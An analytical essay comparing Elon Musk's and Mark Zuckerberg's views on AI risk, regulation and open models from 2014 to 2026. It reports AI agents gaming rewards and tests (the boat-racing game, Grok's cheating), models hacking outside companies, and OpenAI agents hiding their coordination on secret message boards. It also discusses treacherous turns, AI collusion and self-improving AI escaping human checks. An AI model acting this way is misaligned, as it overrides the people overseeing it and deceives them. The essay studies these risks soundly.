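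On 19 November 2014, Zuckerberg hosted Musk for dinner at his home in Palo Alto, along with two of Facebook's leading AI researchers and two other executives. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), a *New York Times* article, is the first public account of the dinner. The Facebook group tried and failed to persuade Musk that he was wrong about the danger of AI. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, remembered him saying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

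In January 2015 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that eventually had over 8,000 signatories. They asked for more research on making AI do "what we want", and thought AI might help to end disease and poverty. The letter does not mention superintelligence, and LeCun of Facebook signed it too, so Musk and Facebook did not disagree over it. Musk also gave the institute $10 million for such research.

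Later that year Musk helped to found OpenAI, which Metz describes as an attempt to create superintelligence with safeguards that would keep it under control. According to Dowd's 2017 *Vanity Fair* article, *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse*, Musk thought it better to try to build such an AI first and share it with the world than to let a few companies or governments keep it to themselves.

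This reasoning deals with a different danger from the demon. Sharing AI would stop a small group of people from monopolising it, but if nobody can control a superintelligence, giving everyone a copy solves nothing and makes it harder to switch off. Zuckerberg made a very similar case for sharing AI in 2024, and faced the same difficulty.

### The speech to the governors

On 15 July 2017, Musk told more than thirty US governors in Rhode Island that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He said that car accidents, plane crashes and bad drugs had harmed some people, but never society as a whole.

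Musk made two arguments for regulation, both recorded in the e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. First, governments usually regulate an industry only after many bad things have happened and the public has protested, and the companies then resist for years. Musk thought this would be too late for AI. Second, a company that doesn't build AI fears that a rival will "crush" it, and its shareholders ask why it isn't moving faster. He argued that only a regulator could make every company pause at once to check that its work was safe.

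As a first step, Musk wanted a government agency to gain "insight" into the state of research before it wrote any rules. Some governors still doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology that companies were only beginning to develop, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*.

He also gave an example, which GeekWire recorded. If an investor told an AI to maximise the value of a portfolio full of defence shares, the AI might send a passenger jet over a war zone, then anonymously tell the fighters below that an enemy aircraft was overhead. This is a better argument than the demon comparison because it explains how the harm would happen. The owner supplies the goal and a war happens to serve it, so the AI needs no hatred or goal of its own. The example also doesn't depend on self-improvement or robots. But it describes a single disaster, after which the owner could presumably still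 switch the AI off, so Musk had not shown how people would lose control permanently.

### "Pretty irresponsible"

Eight days later, Zuckerberg answered questions in a live Facebook broadcast from his backyard. A viewer mentioned an interview in which Musk had named AI as his largest fear for the future, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* quotes him as saying that he was optimistic and did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". He thought this was "really negative" and "in some ways" irresponsible.

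Zuckerberg said that AI was already helping doctors diagnose diseases and match patients with drugs, and that self-driving cars could remove one of the main causes of death. He argued that opposing AI therefore meant opposing safer cars and better diagnosis, and he did not see how people could do that "in good conscience". He accepted that technology can be used for good or bad, and said that people need to be careful about what they build, how they build it and how others will use it, but he found the idea of slowing AI down "really questionable".

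Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." That evening Zuckerberg posted about the promise of AI in medicine and driving, and mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won an award at a leading conference. In *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, Vanian (2017) read this as a hint that Zuckerberg understood the subject well enough.

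Musk's tweet contained no argument, and in 2017 he could not have relied on expert opinion to support him. Pedro Domingos, a professor of machine learning, complained that he and others had tried without success to teach Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers". Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI institute, told a conference in March 2018 that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did not become prominent critics of the technology until 2023.

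### What was in dispute?

Musk and Zuckerberg agreed about self-driving cars. Tesla was developing self-driving software, and Musk later criticized journalists for paying too little attention to the deaths it could prevent. Zuckerberg's objection holds only if a rule against dangerous AI would also delay useful AI. Musk invited this objection because he never said which systems companies should pause. A rule covering all AI research might well have delayed better diagnosis, but a rule covering only systems approaching human ability would have affected almost nothing that existed in 2017.

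Even if safety rules delayed the benefits of AI, they could still save lives overall. Suppose a one-year delay led to a million more deaths on the roads. The world had about 7.5 billion people in 2017, so the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 7,500. If slower medical progress caused another nine million deaths, the threshold would be 1 in 750. Researchers who worry about extinction give much higher estimates of the risk. Zuckerberg therefore needed to argue either that the danger was close to zero or that a delay would not reduce it.

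Zuckerberg came nearest to the first argument in 2016. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016) quotes him as saying that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works" and that most AI of the time only recognised patterns. This was a fair description of AI then, but weaker evidence about the future than it seemed, because companies went on to build far more capable AI by training larger networks on more data, still without understanding how intelligence works.

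The second argument was also available, and was probably stronger. If even the models of 2023 were too weak to make a pause worthwhile, as Amodei argues, a pause in 2017 would have achieved even less. This is not an objection to the agency Musk proposed, which would have begun by gathering information.

The quarrel over AI's benefits rested on a disagreement about whether people can learn from mistakes. In a 2016 interview with the German publisher Axel Springer, Zuckerberg said that people had developed planes first and made them safe afterwards, and that nobody would have built one if safety had come first. A reader in the forum discussion *Scary Mark Zuckerberg interview on AI risks where the Facebook founder says* suggested a different comparison, with physicists who considered whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere before anyone detonated one. A plane crash kills the people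 on board, and engineers learn from it. Zuckerberg's approach suits AI if its failures are like that, as most have been so far, but not if an early mistake is permanent. Musk wanted rules in advance because of that possibility.

Measured against the four claims on which the scenario rests, neither man had covered much of it by the end of 2017.

| Claim | Musk | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| AI could improve itself until it far surpassed people | He predicted that machines would do everything better than people, but not how | He thought nobody was close to understanding intelligence |
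| It would seek resources and power | The defence-share example shows a harmful means to an ordinary goal | No answer |
| It would succeed in getting them | He said it could start a war with fake news and forged emails | No answer |
| People would fail to correct it | He expected regulation to come too late | He expected people to build carefully and fix problems as they arose |

Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg discussed AI taking over AI research, the usual reason for expecting a sudden change. They also did not discuss why people with their own AI could not defend themselves, or whether anyone could design a machine that would not resist being switched off. Zuckerberg's remark that technology can serve good or ill is about misuse by people, whereas the worry about superintelligence is that it might do harm that nobody chose. Metz gives a small example from OpenAI, whose researchers trained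 a system to win points in a boat-racing game. It did so by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats.

Musk made it easier to miss this point by warning about several dangers at once. He warned the governors about lost jobs and propaganda as well as extinction. In September 2017 he tweeted that competition between countries for "AI superiority" was the most likely cause of a third world war, which could happen even if people had full control of their machines. Jude, an analyst Jones interviewed for TechNewsWorld, summed up Musk's fear as "what happens if a computer wakes up" and decides against humanity, but the defence-share example doesn't require a computer to do either.

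Zuckerberg made a partial concession in April 2018, when he told Congress that many of Facebook's AI systems reached their decisions in ways that people did not properly understand. He called this a central question for the next decade and beyond, as Metz reports. This problem bears directly on the fourth claim, because people can't easily correct a system whose decisions they don't understand. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Metz that he found both men's views extreme.

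### The pause letter and xAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he signed a second open letter from the Future of Life Institute. The signatories, who included Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. They also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, a question the 2015 letter had not raised. LeCun refused to sign the 2023 letter, saying he disagreed with its premise.

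Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced it in July and released its first model, Grok, in November. Critics suspected that he wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up. The timing supports this suspicion, since xAI had no model close to GPT-4 and a six-month pause would hardly have slowed it. However, Musk had been asking for regulation since 2014, and for most of that time he had no such company to protect.

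Musk explained that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but since that did not seem realistic, he would try to build a good one. He had described the same pressure to the governors in 2017, saying that companies build AI because they fear their rivals will.

In 2023 interviews, Musk also said that xAI's systems should seek the truth above all and try to understand the universe. He expected a superintelligence with these aims to spare humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. He compared this to how people treat chimpanzees, which they could wipe out but mostly want to protect.

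The argument has several weaknesses. Understanding the universe is an open-ended goal, and an AI could always use more telescopes, computers and energy to pursue it, so it is the kind of goal for which instrumental convergence is most worrying. Being interesting is also poor protection. People have kept chimpanzees in laboratories because they found them interesting, and have destroyed much of the forest where wild ones live. A curious AI might keep a small population of humans for study, or decide to replace them with something more interesting. Developers would also still have to train the AI to want the truth, and they do not know how to give an AI any goal reliably.

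Musk also argued that teaching an AI to say things it believes to be false is dangerous. This idea is more defensible, because an AI that reported its plans and mistakes honestly would be much easier to correct, whatever its other goals. But an AI could be curious about the universe without being honest with people.

In March 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%, and he thought the good outcomes outweighed the bad. Odds like these would be a strong reason not to build a superintelligence if nobody else were going to. His decision to build one makes sense only if others will do so anyway and xAI's would be safer than theirs. It also has a drawback he had pointed out himself, which is that another competitor gives the others more reason to hurry.

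### Zuckerberg's case for open AI

In January 2024, Zuckerberg announced that Meta also intended to build general intelligence, and that he wanted to "open source it responsibly" so that everyone could benefit. He expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips by the end of the year. Zuckerberg had once used the word "irresponsible" about Musk, and now the computer scientist Wendy Hall said it was "so irresponsible for a company to suggest it", according to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*.

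Zuckerberg set out his reasons in July in a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which he published with a new version of Llama, Meta's language model. Meta let anyone download Llama's weights and run the model on their own machines, though its licence had some restrictions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models private and sold access instead.

The letter finally turns to unintended harm, which is something like Musk's fear and which Zuckerberg separates from intended harm. His examples range from bad medical advice to models that copy themselves or pursue a goal so hard that humanity suffers. He thinks most worries about AI, including the most catastrophic, are of this kind. He argues that open models should be safer in this respect because more people can examine them, which he says has historically made open-source software more secure.

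The comparison with software is only partly right. Programmers can find and repair faults in open-source code by reading it, but nobody can read a model's weights in this way, as Zuckerberg had in effect told Congress. Outsiders can still learn a good deal by testing an open model and studying its internals, and some will notice things Meta's staff missed. But even when they find a fault, Meta cannot withdraw the model, as a company with a private model could. It can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

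Zuckerberg's answer to intentional harm is a balance of strength. If everyone has similar models, he argues, governments and large institutions with more computing power can use theirs to "check bad actors with less compute". Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, told Time that an attacker needs to be lucky only once while defenders must succeed every time, and that a virus can kill within days when a treatment may take years. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute added that some large actors, such as authoritarian states, are not benevolent. Zuckerberg's argument also assumes that each side's AI does what its owner wants. That is reasonable when the threat is a criminal using a chatbot, but Musk worried that an AI might not do what its owner wants.

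The letter also served Meta's interests. Zuckerberg wrote of his frustration with Apple, whose rules limit what Meta can offer on iPhones, and he did not want to depend on another company's AI. He noted that his competitors make money by selling access to private models, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the dangers of open ones. Both points about commercial motives are fair, but neither shows whether open models are safe.

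Musk praised the letter, and xAI had released the weights of its first model in March. The two men now agreed more about sharing AI than about regulating it. In August Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and to be able to shut their models down. Meta opposed the bill, which could have limited what the company released. The governor vetoed it in September.

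Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a company that releases every model cannot undo the release of one that turns out to be dangerous. In 2024, Zuckerberg wrote as though this risk were manageable. A year later, he said Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

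## Where do Musk and Zuckerberg stand now, and whose argument holds?

By late 2026 Musk and Zuckerberg were both building AI that they expected to surpass people, and both had acknowledged that humanity might fail to control it. They still disagreed about how serious that danger was and how to reduce it. Musk's estimate of the risk had hardly changed since 2024. Zuckerberg, who had dismissed such fears in 2017, now had a detailed theory of how people could stay in charge.

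### Musk's latest odds

In a 2025 television interview, Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. Musk answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", within five to ten years, according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*. When The Economist asked him in July 2026 whether the risk was still 10–20%, he did not dispute the figure. 新浪网's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026), a Chinese report on the Economist interview, gives his advice in its headline as "don't press stop, enjoy the ride". In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave his figure as about 20%.

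On 1 December Musk told Tablet magazine that civilisation was at its technological peak and still rising. He added that the chance of a superintelligence getting out of control and destroying all or nearly all of humanity was not zero, as 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026). "Not zero" could mean 20% or one in a million, so we can learn little from the remark about whether he has changed his mind.

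Oddly, Musk's figure has not changed since he first gave it in 2024, even though AI has since taken over much of the work of AI research and broken into several companies' computers. Someone who calculated the risk from evidence would probably have revised it up or down. Musk has not explained how he arrived at the figure, so it shows that he is seriously concerned but adds little to estimates from people who publish their reasoning.

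In a 2026 interview, Musk said the most likely outcome was an "age of amazing abundance". He also thought people were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, because AI would exceed human intelligence by far more than humans exceed chimpanzees. If people could no longer decide their own future, that would be a takeover, even if they were rich. Musk therefore seems to expect the loss of control he once warned about and to hope that it will turn out well.

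### What Musk said under oath

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission for which he had helped found it. He testified in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On the first day, he said of AI, "It could kill us all." He added that he had "extreme concerns" and that AI was fast approaching the point where it could surpass human intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026)).

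Musk traced OpenAI's origin to a 2015 argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. He testified that Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life of the future (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, then questioned Musk about safety. Musk replied that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit, Axios reported in *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). When Savitt asked whether a for-profit structure was a safety risk, Musk said that it created "some safety risk". Savitt asked whether xAI, Musk's own for-profit AI company, had the same risk, and Musk answered "Yes" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). This claim is more moderate than his first and more plausible, because a company that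 needs revenue has a reason to release models early but also a reason to avoid a scandal.

The court never examined whether Musk was right about AI's danger to humanity. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred both sides from discussing it and told Musk's lawyers that, despite these risks, their client was creating a company "in the exact same space" (Fortune, 2026). *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late.

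### Why he builds it anyway

Musk has given several reasons for building what he fears. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would want to be there to see it even if it weren't (Hetzner (2025), *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). That wish, even if honest, cannot justify a risk to everyone else. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, he argued that China would otherwise win. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survived, as long as the AI was conscious and intelligent.

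Musk's main justification is still the one he gave in 2023, that he can't stop others from building superintelligence and so should try to build a good one. Whether this makes sense depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that xAI builds the first superintelligence, R the risk of catastrophe if another company does, and x the risk if xAI does. Let d be the amount by which competition from xAI raises R, because it makes the others hurry. Musk's entry into the race lowers the overall risk only if:

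q × (R − x) > (1 − q) × d

Suppose R is 20%, xAI has a one-in-ten chance of being first, and it would halve the risk to 10% if it were. The left side is then one percentage point, so the decision is right only if competition from xAI adds less than about 1.1 points to the risk from everyone else.

The public evidence gives little reason to think that q is large or that x is lower than R. In May 2026 Grok was about five months behind OpenAI's best model, Ostrovsky reports, and xAI had just handed all the computing power at one of its two giant data centres to Anthropic. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests, while the best OpenAI model cheated in fewer than one in a hundred. Cheating on tasks does not measure the risk of takeover, but a company that means to build the safest superintelligence ought to have models that cheat less than its rivals' models do. Mowshowitz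 writes that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk responded by calling such teams powerless and useful only for reassuring outsiders.

On 12 September 2026, when Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, Musk replied "Dario is right" (Gulf News, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). Musk made no commitment, unlike Altman. Two days later, President Trump called the idea behind Amodei's essay a "sick conspiracy". In *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) complained that Musk had given up nothing by agreeing, and that neither he nor Altman had defended the idea by 17 September.

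Musk has shown no sign of slowing down since. On 22 November he wrote that SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, did not use AI for a recent landing, "but we will be using a lot of SI in the future". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, takes "SI" to mean superintelligence. But Musk may have meant AI, since Trump had recently declared that "artificial intelligence" should be called "super intelligence", as the political blogger BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) recounts in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*.

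### Does his conduct undermine his warnings?

Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) points out that, in his lawsuit, Musk asked jurors to distrust OpenAI's profit motive but overlook his own. His conduct is hard to reconcile with his warnings, but this doesn't make the warnings false. The arguments about misaligned goals and the usefulness of power would be just as strong or weak if Musk had never repeated them.

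His conduct matters more when a claim rests only on his own judgement, as the 20% figure does. His conduct suggests either that he doesn't fully believe the number, which would be a reason to discount it, or that he believes it and is going ahead anyway.

If he does believe it, his behaviour supports another of his warnings. He told the governors in 2017 that companies would keep building AI because they feared their rivals would crush them, and he is building it himself while putting the chance of catastrophe at one in five.

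### Zuckerberg turns to superintelligence

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Zuckerberg made its chief, Alexandr Wang, central to his AI plans. The next month, in a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI had begun to improve itself, though slowly, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He accused others in the industry of wanting to control it centrally and automate all valuable work, and said Meta would give everyone a superintelligence of their own.

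He developed this into a theory of safety in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Meta published on 10 August 2026, days after the company admitted that one of its models had hacked another firm during a test. Most of the 6,500-word essay is about jobs, data centres, national security and what people could do with a personal AI agent. Near the end he turns to what he calls the ultimate question, how humanity will keep control of AI. He accepts that AI might gain enough power to put humanity "in peril", a possibility he had dismissed in 2017.

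His argument has five steps.

1. People have conflicting values, so no single superintelligence could serve them all. It would have to put some people's values first, and could not be benevolent to everyone.
2. A single superintelligence, or the few people who controlled it, would hold power that nobody could check. History gives little reason to trust such power.
3. People and institutions with competing interests already check one another, in politics and in markets.
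4. If everyone had a superintelligent agent aligned with their own goals, these checks would continue to work.
5. Safety therefore comes from distributing superintelligence widely. Several leading companies whose models had different values would make the balance stronger.

Zuckerberg gives the example of a person who alone has a superintelligent lawyer and wins cases without deserving to. If everyone had one, he argues, the courts would be fairer than they are today, because litigants now have very unequal skills and resources. He makes the same argument about hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their own systems.

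The first step in Zuckerberg's argument is true but not enough to support his conclusion. People disagree about religion, taxes and exams, and no AI could please them all. But almost everyone agrees that an AI should not kill them or prevent them from switching it off, and an AI could respect those limits without settling any other dispute. Zuckerberg's own agents would need common limits too, because he says they must stay within "legal and safety boundaries", and somebody has to decide what those are.

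The lawyer example depends on conditions that might not hold. The judge has to be able to follow both sides' arguments. If no human could follow either lawyer's reasoning, people would need another AI to judge the case, and they would have to trust it. The lawyers would also have to be about equally good, but Meta intends to offer a free version and auction extra computing power, so a rich company could usually afford a better lawyer than its opponent. Above all, both lawyers would have to serve their clients. If they secretly preferred a settlement that served their own interests, both clients would lose, and having two lawyers instead of one would not help.

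### Would the agents check one another?

Zuckerberg recognises that his plan requires alignment, which he defines as making an agent share the goals of the person it works for. He argues that people won't hand sensitive tasks to an agent they don't trust. He concludes that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise agents, developers will have solved alignment.

Widespread use would be good evidence that agents were reliable at everyday tasks, and billions of users would notice many faults that a company's testers had missed. But it wouldn't show that the agents deserved people's trust, because an AI preparing a "treacherous turn" would also behave well until it was powerful enough to resist control.

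If alignment might fail, a balance among AI systems is most useful when they fail independently. Suppose each superintelligence has a 30% chance of being misaligned. The table compares one developer with five, first with independent failures and then with a 20% chance that a flaw in their shared methods affects every system.

| | One developer | Five, independent faults | Five, partly shared faults |
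|---|---|---|---|
| Every system is misaligned | 30% | 0.2% | 20% |
| At least one is misaligned | 30% | 83% | 59% |

If the faults in different AI systems are independent, people would very likely have at least one trustworthy AI on their side, which is the best case for Zuckerberg's view. If the systems share a flaw, most of this benefit disappears. In either case, more developers make it more likely that at least one dangerous system exists, so the others would have to be able to contain it.

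AI companies use similar training methods, and some train their models on the output of rivals' models, a practice called distillation. Ostrovsky reports that Musk seemed to concede in court that xAI did this to some extent with OpenAI's models. Distillation could copy faults along with abilities. Zuckerberg wants US policy to protect it because it helps open models keep up, but it would also make competing systems more alike, and his theory depends on them being different.

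The number of agents can also give a false impression of variety. Billions of personal agents running on one Meta model would be copies of a single system, with the same flaws. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open AI is important. But he told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it had designed. He wants as much competition as possible, which fits Zuckerberg's theory better than Meta's dominance would.

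Misaligned agents might also cooperate against people, and even a conspiracy among billions of them might stay secret. Copies of the same model would tend to make the same choice, so there might be no informers. If a billion agents instead decided independently and one in a thousand reported the conspiracy, there would be a million informers. OpenAI's agents have already shown that copies can coordinate. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, they set up secret message boards to plan their hacking, and rebuilt them after OpenAI found and deleted the first ones. Those agents all belonged to one company and were working on similar tasks, so this is weak evidence about whether agents from rival companies would collude.

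Even loyal agents might not keep humanity in control, because people could gradually lose their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. Zuckerberg's plan would soften this loss somewhat, since people with capable agents of their own would have more bargaining power than people without them.

### If one AI pulls ahead

Zuckerberg identifies the most serious threat to his own theory. Once AI can improve itself, he writes, any company that doesn't devote a substantial share of its computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. Such an AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined, even with a fraction of the world's chips, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

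The arithmetic supports him. If a self-improving AI runs on a fraction f of all computing power and uses it m times as efficiently as everyone else, its share of the total effective computing power is:

mf / (mf + 1 − f)

| Share of the world's computing power | Equally efficient | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 31% | 53% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 71% | 96% |

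At 100 times the efficiency, about 1% of the world's computing power would be enough to match everyone else.

Zuckerberg proposes two ways of keeping a balance. Several companies might reach self-improvement at about the same time, though he doubts that anyone could count on the resulting systems being benevolent. He prefers that companies build enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

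Having most of the chips would not guarantee people most of the intelligence. If 80% of the chips served people and the self-improving AI used the other 20% four times as efficiently, the two sides would be evenly matched. People would keep their lead only if every improvement quickly reached their own agents. Those improvements would come from the AI they were trying to keep in check, which might withhold some or design the new agents to serve its own interests, as Agent-4 does with its successor in *AI 2027*. Competition also works against the plan, because a company that gave 30% of its chips to self-improvement might overtake one that gave 20%.

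Zuckerberg also says that an AI improving itself is "by definition" advancing its own goals. That's wrong, because an AI can do research on its successors for purposes that people have set, as OpenAI's does now. He adds that an AI with its own goals is not inherently harmful if the balance of power still favours people, and that companies should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if it shows signs of harmful behaviour. He doesn't explain how people would recognise harmful behaviour in an AI that hid it, what adjustment would stop one that had already pulled ahead, or why rivals under pressure not to fall behind would coordinate.

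### Mistakes that people can't undo

Chan and Ortutay report that Anthony Aguirre, who wrote *Control Inversion*, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and asked what made Meta think that it "or anyone" could control something far more capable. Zuckerberg would answer that no one has to control a superintelligence alone because other superintelligences would check it, but that depends on people controlling those other superintelligences.

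Platformer, a technology newsletter whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, criticised the essay for treating safety as a matter of who holds power rather than whether anyone can control the AI. It also said the essay didn't explain how the plan would handle a disaster from which people couldn't recover, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg does propose restricting the physical materials needed for biological weapons and speeding up the approval of treatments. He would also give the government early versions of new models, so that engineers could repair critical systems before release. But if AI began to help people make dangerous compounds, he would change course after "harmful examples emerge", the same approach as in his 2016 comparison with aeroplanes.

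A month after the essay, in September 2026, Zuckerberg posted that customer demand and legal liability already give companies an incentive to align their AI. This is true of ordinary faults. Nobody wants an assistant that deletes their files, and a company that ships one can expect lawsuits. The incentive is much weaker for a catastrophe, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, and nobody could sue if everyone died. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected loss to the world is $1 trillion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $10 billion, a hundredth as much.

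### The danger of secret AI

The best defence of Zuckerberg is that the alternatives may be worse. He says "the most dangerous scenario" is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A company that did so could gain an enormous lead without anyone outside knowing. If its model was misaligned, no outsider would be testing it and nobody would have a comparable AI to stop it. If the model was aligned with the company's leaders, they might use it to take power.

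People who worry most about misalignment have reasons to agree with much of this. In *AI 2027* the danger grows while one company uses its best AI internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal too. Restricting superintelligence to a few approved companies would make that situation permanent. Zuckerberg told Axios, in an interview for *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk others discuss.

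But a company can restrict access to a model without keeping it secret, by letting the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed examine it. If they found it dangerous, the company could still hold it back, whereas nobody could recall an open model. Zuckerberg has taken a step in this direction by giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and to review whether each release meets them. He also wrote that no one, himself included, should be the sole decision-maker.

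Meta's conduct doesn't entirely match the theory either. Zuckerberg had warned that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk, but Meta delayed its Muse model for months, according to *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The delay was probably sensible, but it meant that Meta kept a powerful model to itself while making sure it was ready.

Platformer points out that many of the essay's policies, such as faster construction of data centres and legal protection for distillation, would benefit Meta. As with Musk, that is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to reject it. Zuckerberg is right that concentrated power is dangerous, but he hasn't shown that giving everyone a superintelligence would be safer when nobody knows how to align one.

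### Alexandr Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026, Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, gave a warning that sounded more like Musk than Zuckerberg. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. According to Lichtenberg, Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving, that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were practical know-how, "plumbing" and experiments. He also feared that research could move too fast for people to understand or monitor (Kanchwala, *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*).

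Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or staying in control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He criticised the "lazy thinking" of colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. He said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

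After the post alarmed commentators on both the left and the right, Wang said he was proud of the safety work he and Zuckerberg had done. According to Giella, he mentioned Zuckerberg's call for every lab, including Meta's, to devote the vast majority of its computing power to serving people rather than self-improvement.

The two men agree that people should direct AI and that self-improvement needs limits. However, Wang's second point is a problem for Zuckerberg's theory, because if people couldn't control one superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, they would have no obvious way to direct billions of them. Zuckerberg can reply that personal agents needn't be that powerful, but in his essay he promises everyone "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within a few years. Zuckerberg and Wang also differ in tone. In August Zuckerberg was surprised that AI developers'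 discussions were so "filled with doom", and three months later Wang, who heads his laboratory, described how humanity might lose control.

Wang's position has the same problem as Musk's, because he is helping to build what he warns about. But he at least says the outcome depends on what leaders choose, which implies they could choose not to build it.

### What they share and where they differ

Set against the four claims behind the scenario, both men accept much more of it than they did in 2017.

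| Claim | Musk in 2026 | Zuckerberg in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could improve itself until it far surpassed people | He expects AI to surpass people soon, and by a very wide margin | He expects self-improvement, with perhaps a hundredfold gain in efficiency |
| It would seek resources and power | He warns of a *Terminator* outcome but gives no detailed argument | He says a self-improving AI would pursue its own goals, which he doesn't consider harmful in itself |
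| It would succeed in getting them | He thinks people are unlikely to be in control in ten years | It could outweigh everyone else combined, unless people direct most of the computing power |
| People would fail to correct it | He hopes that AI will have good values | He relies on competing agents, and on companies to watch for harm and coordinate |

They also share a fear of concentrated power, which led Musk to help found OpenAI and Zuckerberg to argue for open models. Each runs a company that would gain a great deal of power by succeeding, and both cite competition with China as a reason to keep building.

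Musk is closer to the truth about the danger because he has always taken seriously the possibility that an AI might not do what anyone wants. His remedy is weak because it depends on giving a superintelligence the right values, which nobody knows how to do, and on xAI doing this better than its rivals, for which there is little evidence. Zuckerberg has thought more carefully about who should hold power and why a single "benevolent" AI shouldn't be trusted, and his objection to secret development is strong. But a balance among AI agents protects people only if enough of them are loyal and none gets too far ahead, so it can't replace alignment.

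Musk and Zuckerberg disagree less about slowing AI development than their public statements suggest. Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down but has done nothing visible to carry it out. Zuckerberg opposes policies that delay American models because foreign ones might overtake them. But Meta's essay also says that taking more time over new risks may be safer when American companies are more than a few months ahead. An agreement that also slowed China, and that each side could verify, would answer his main objection.
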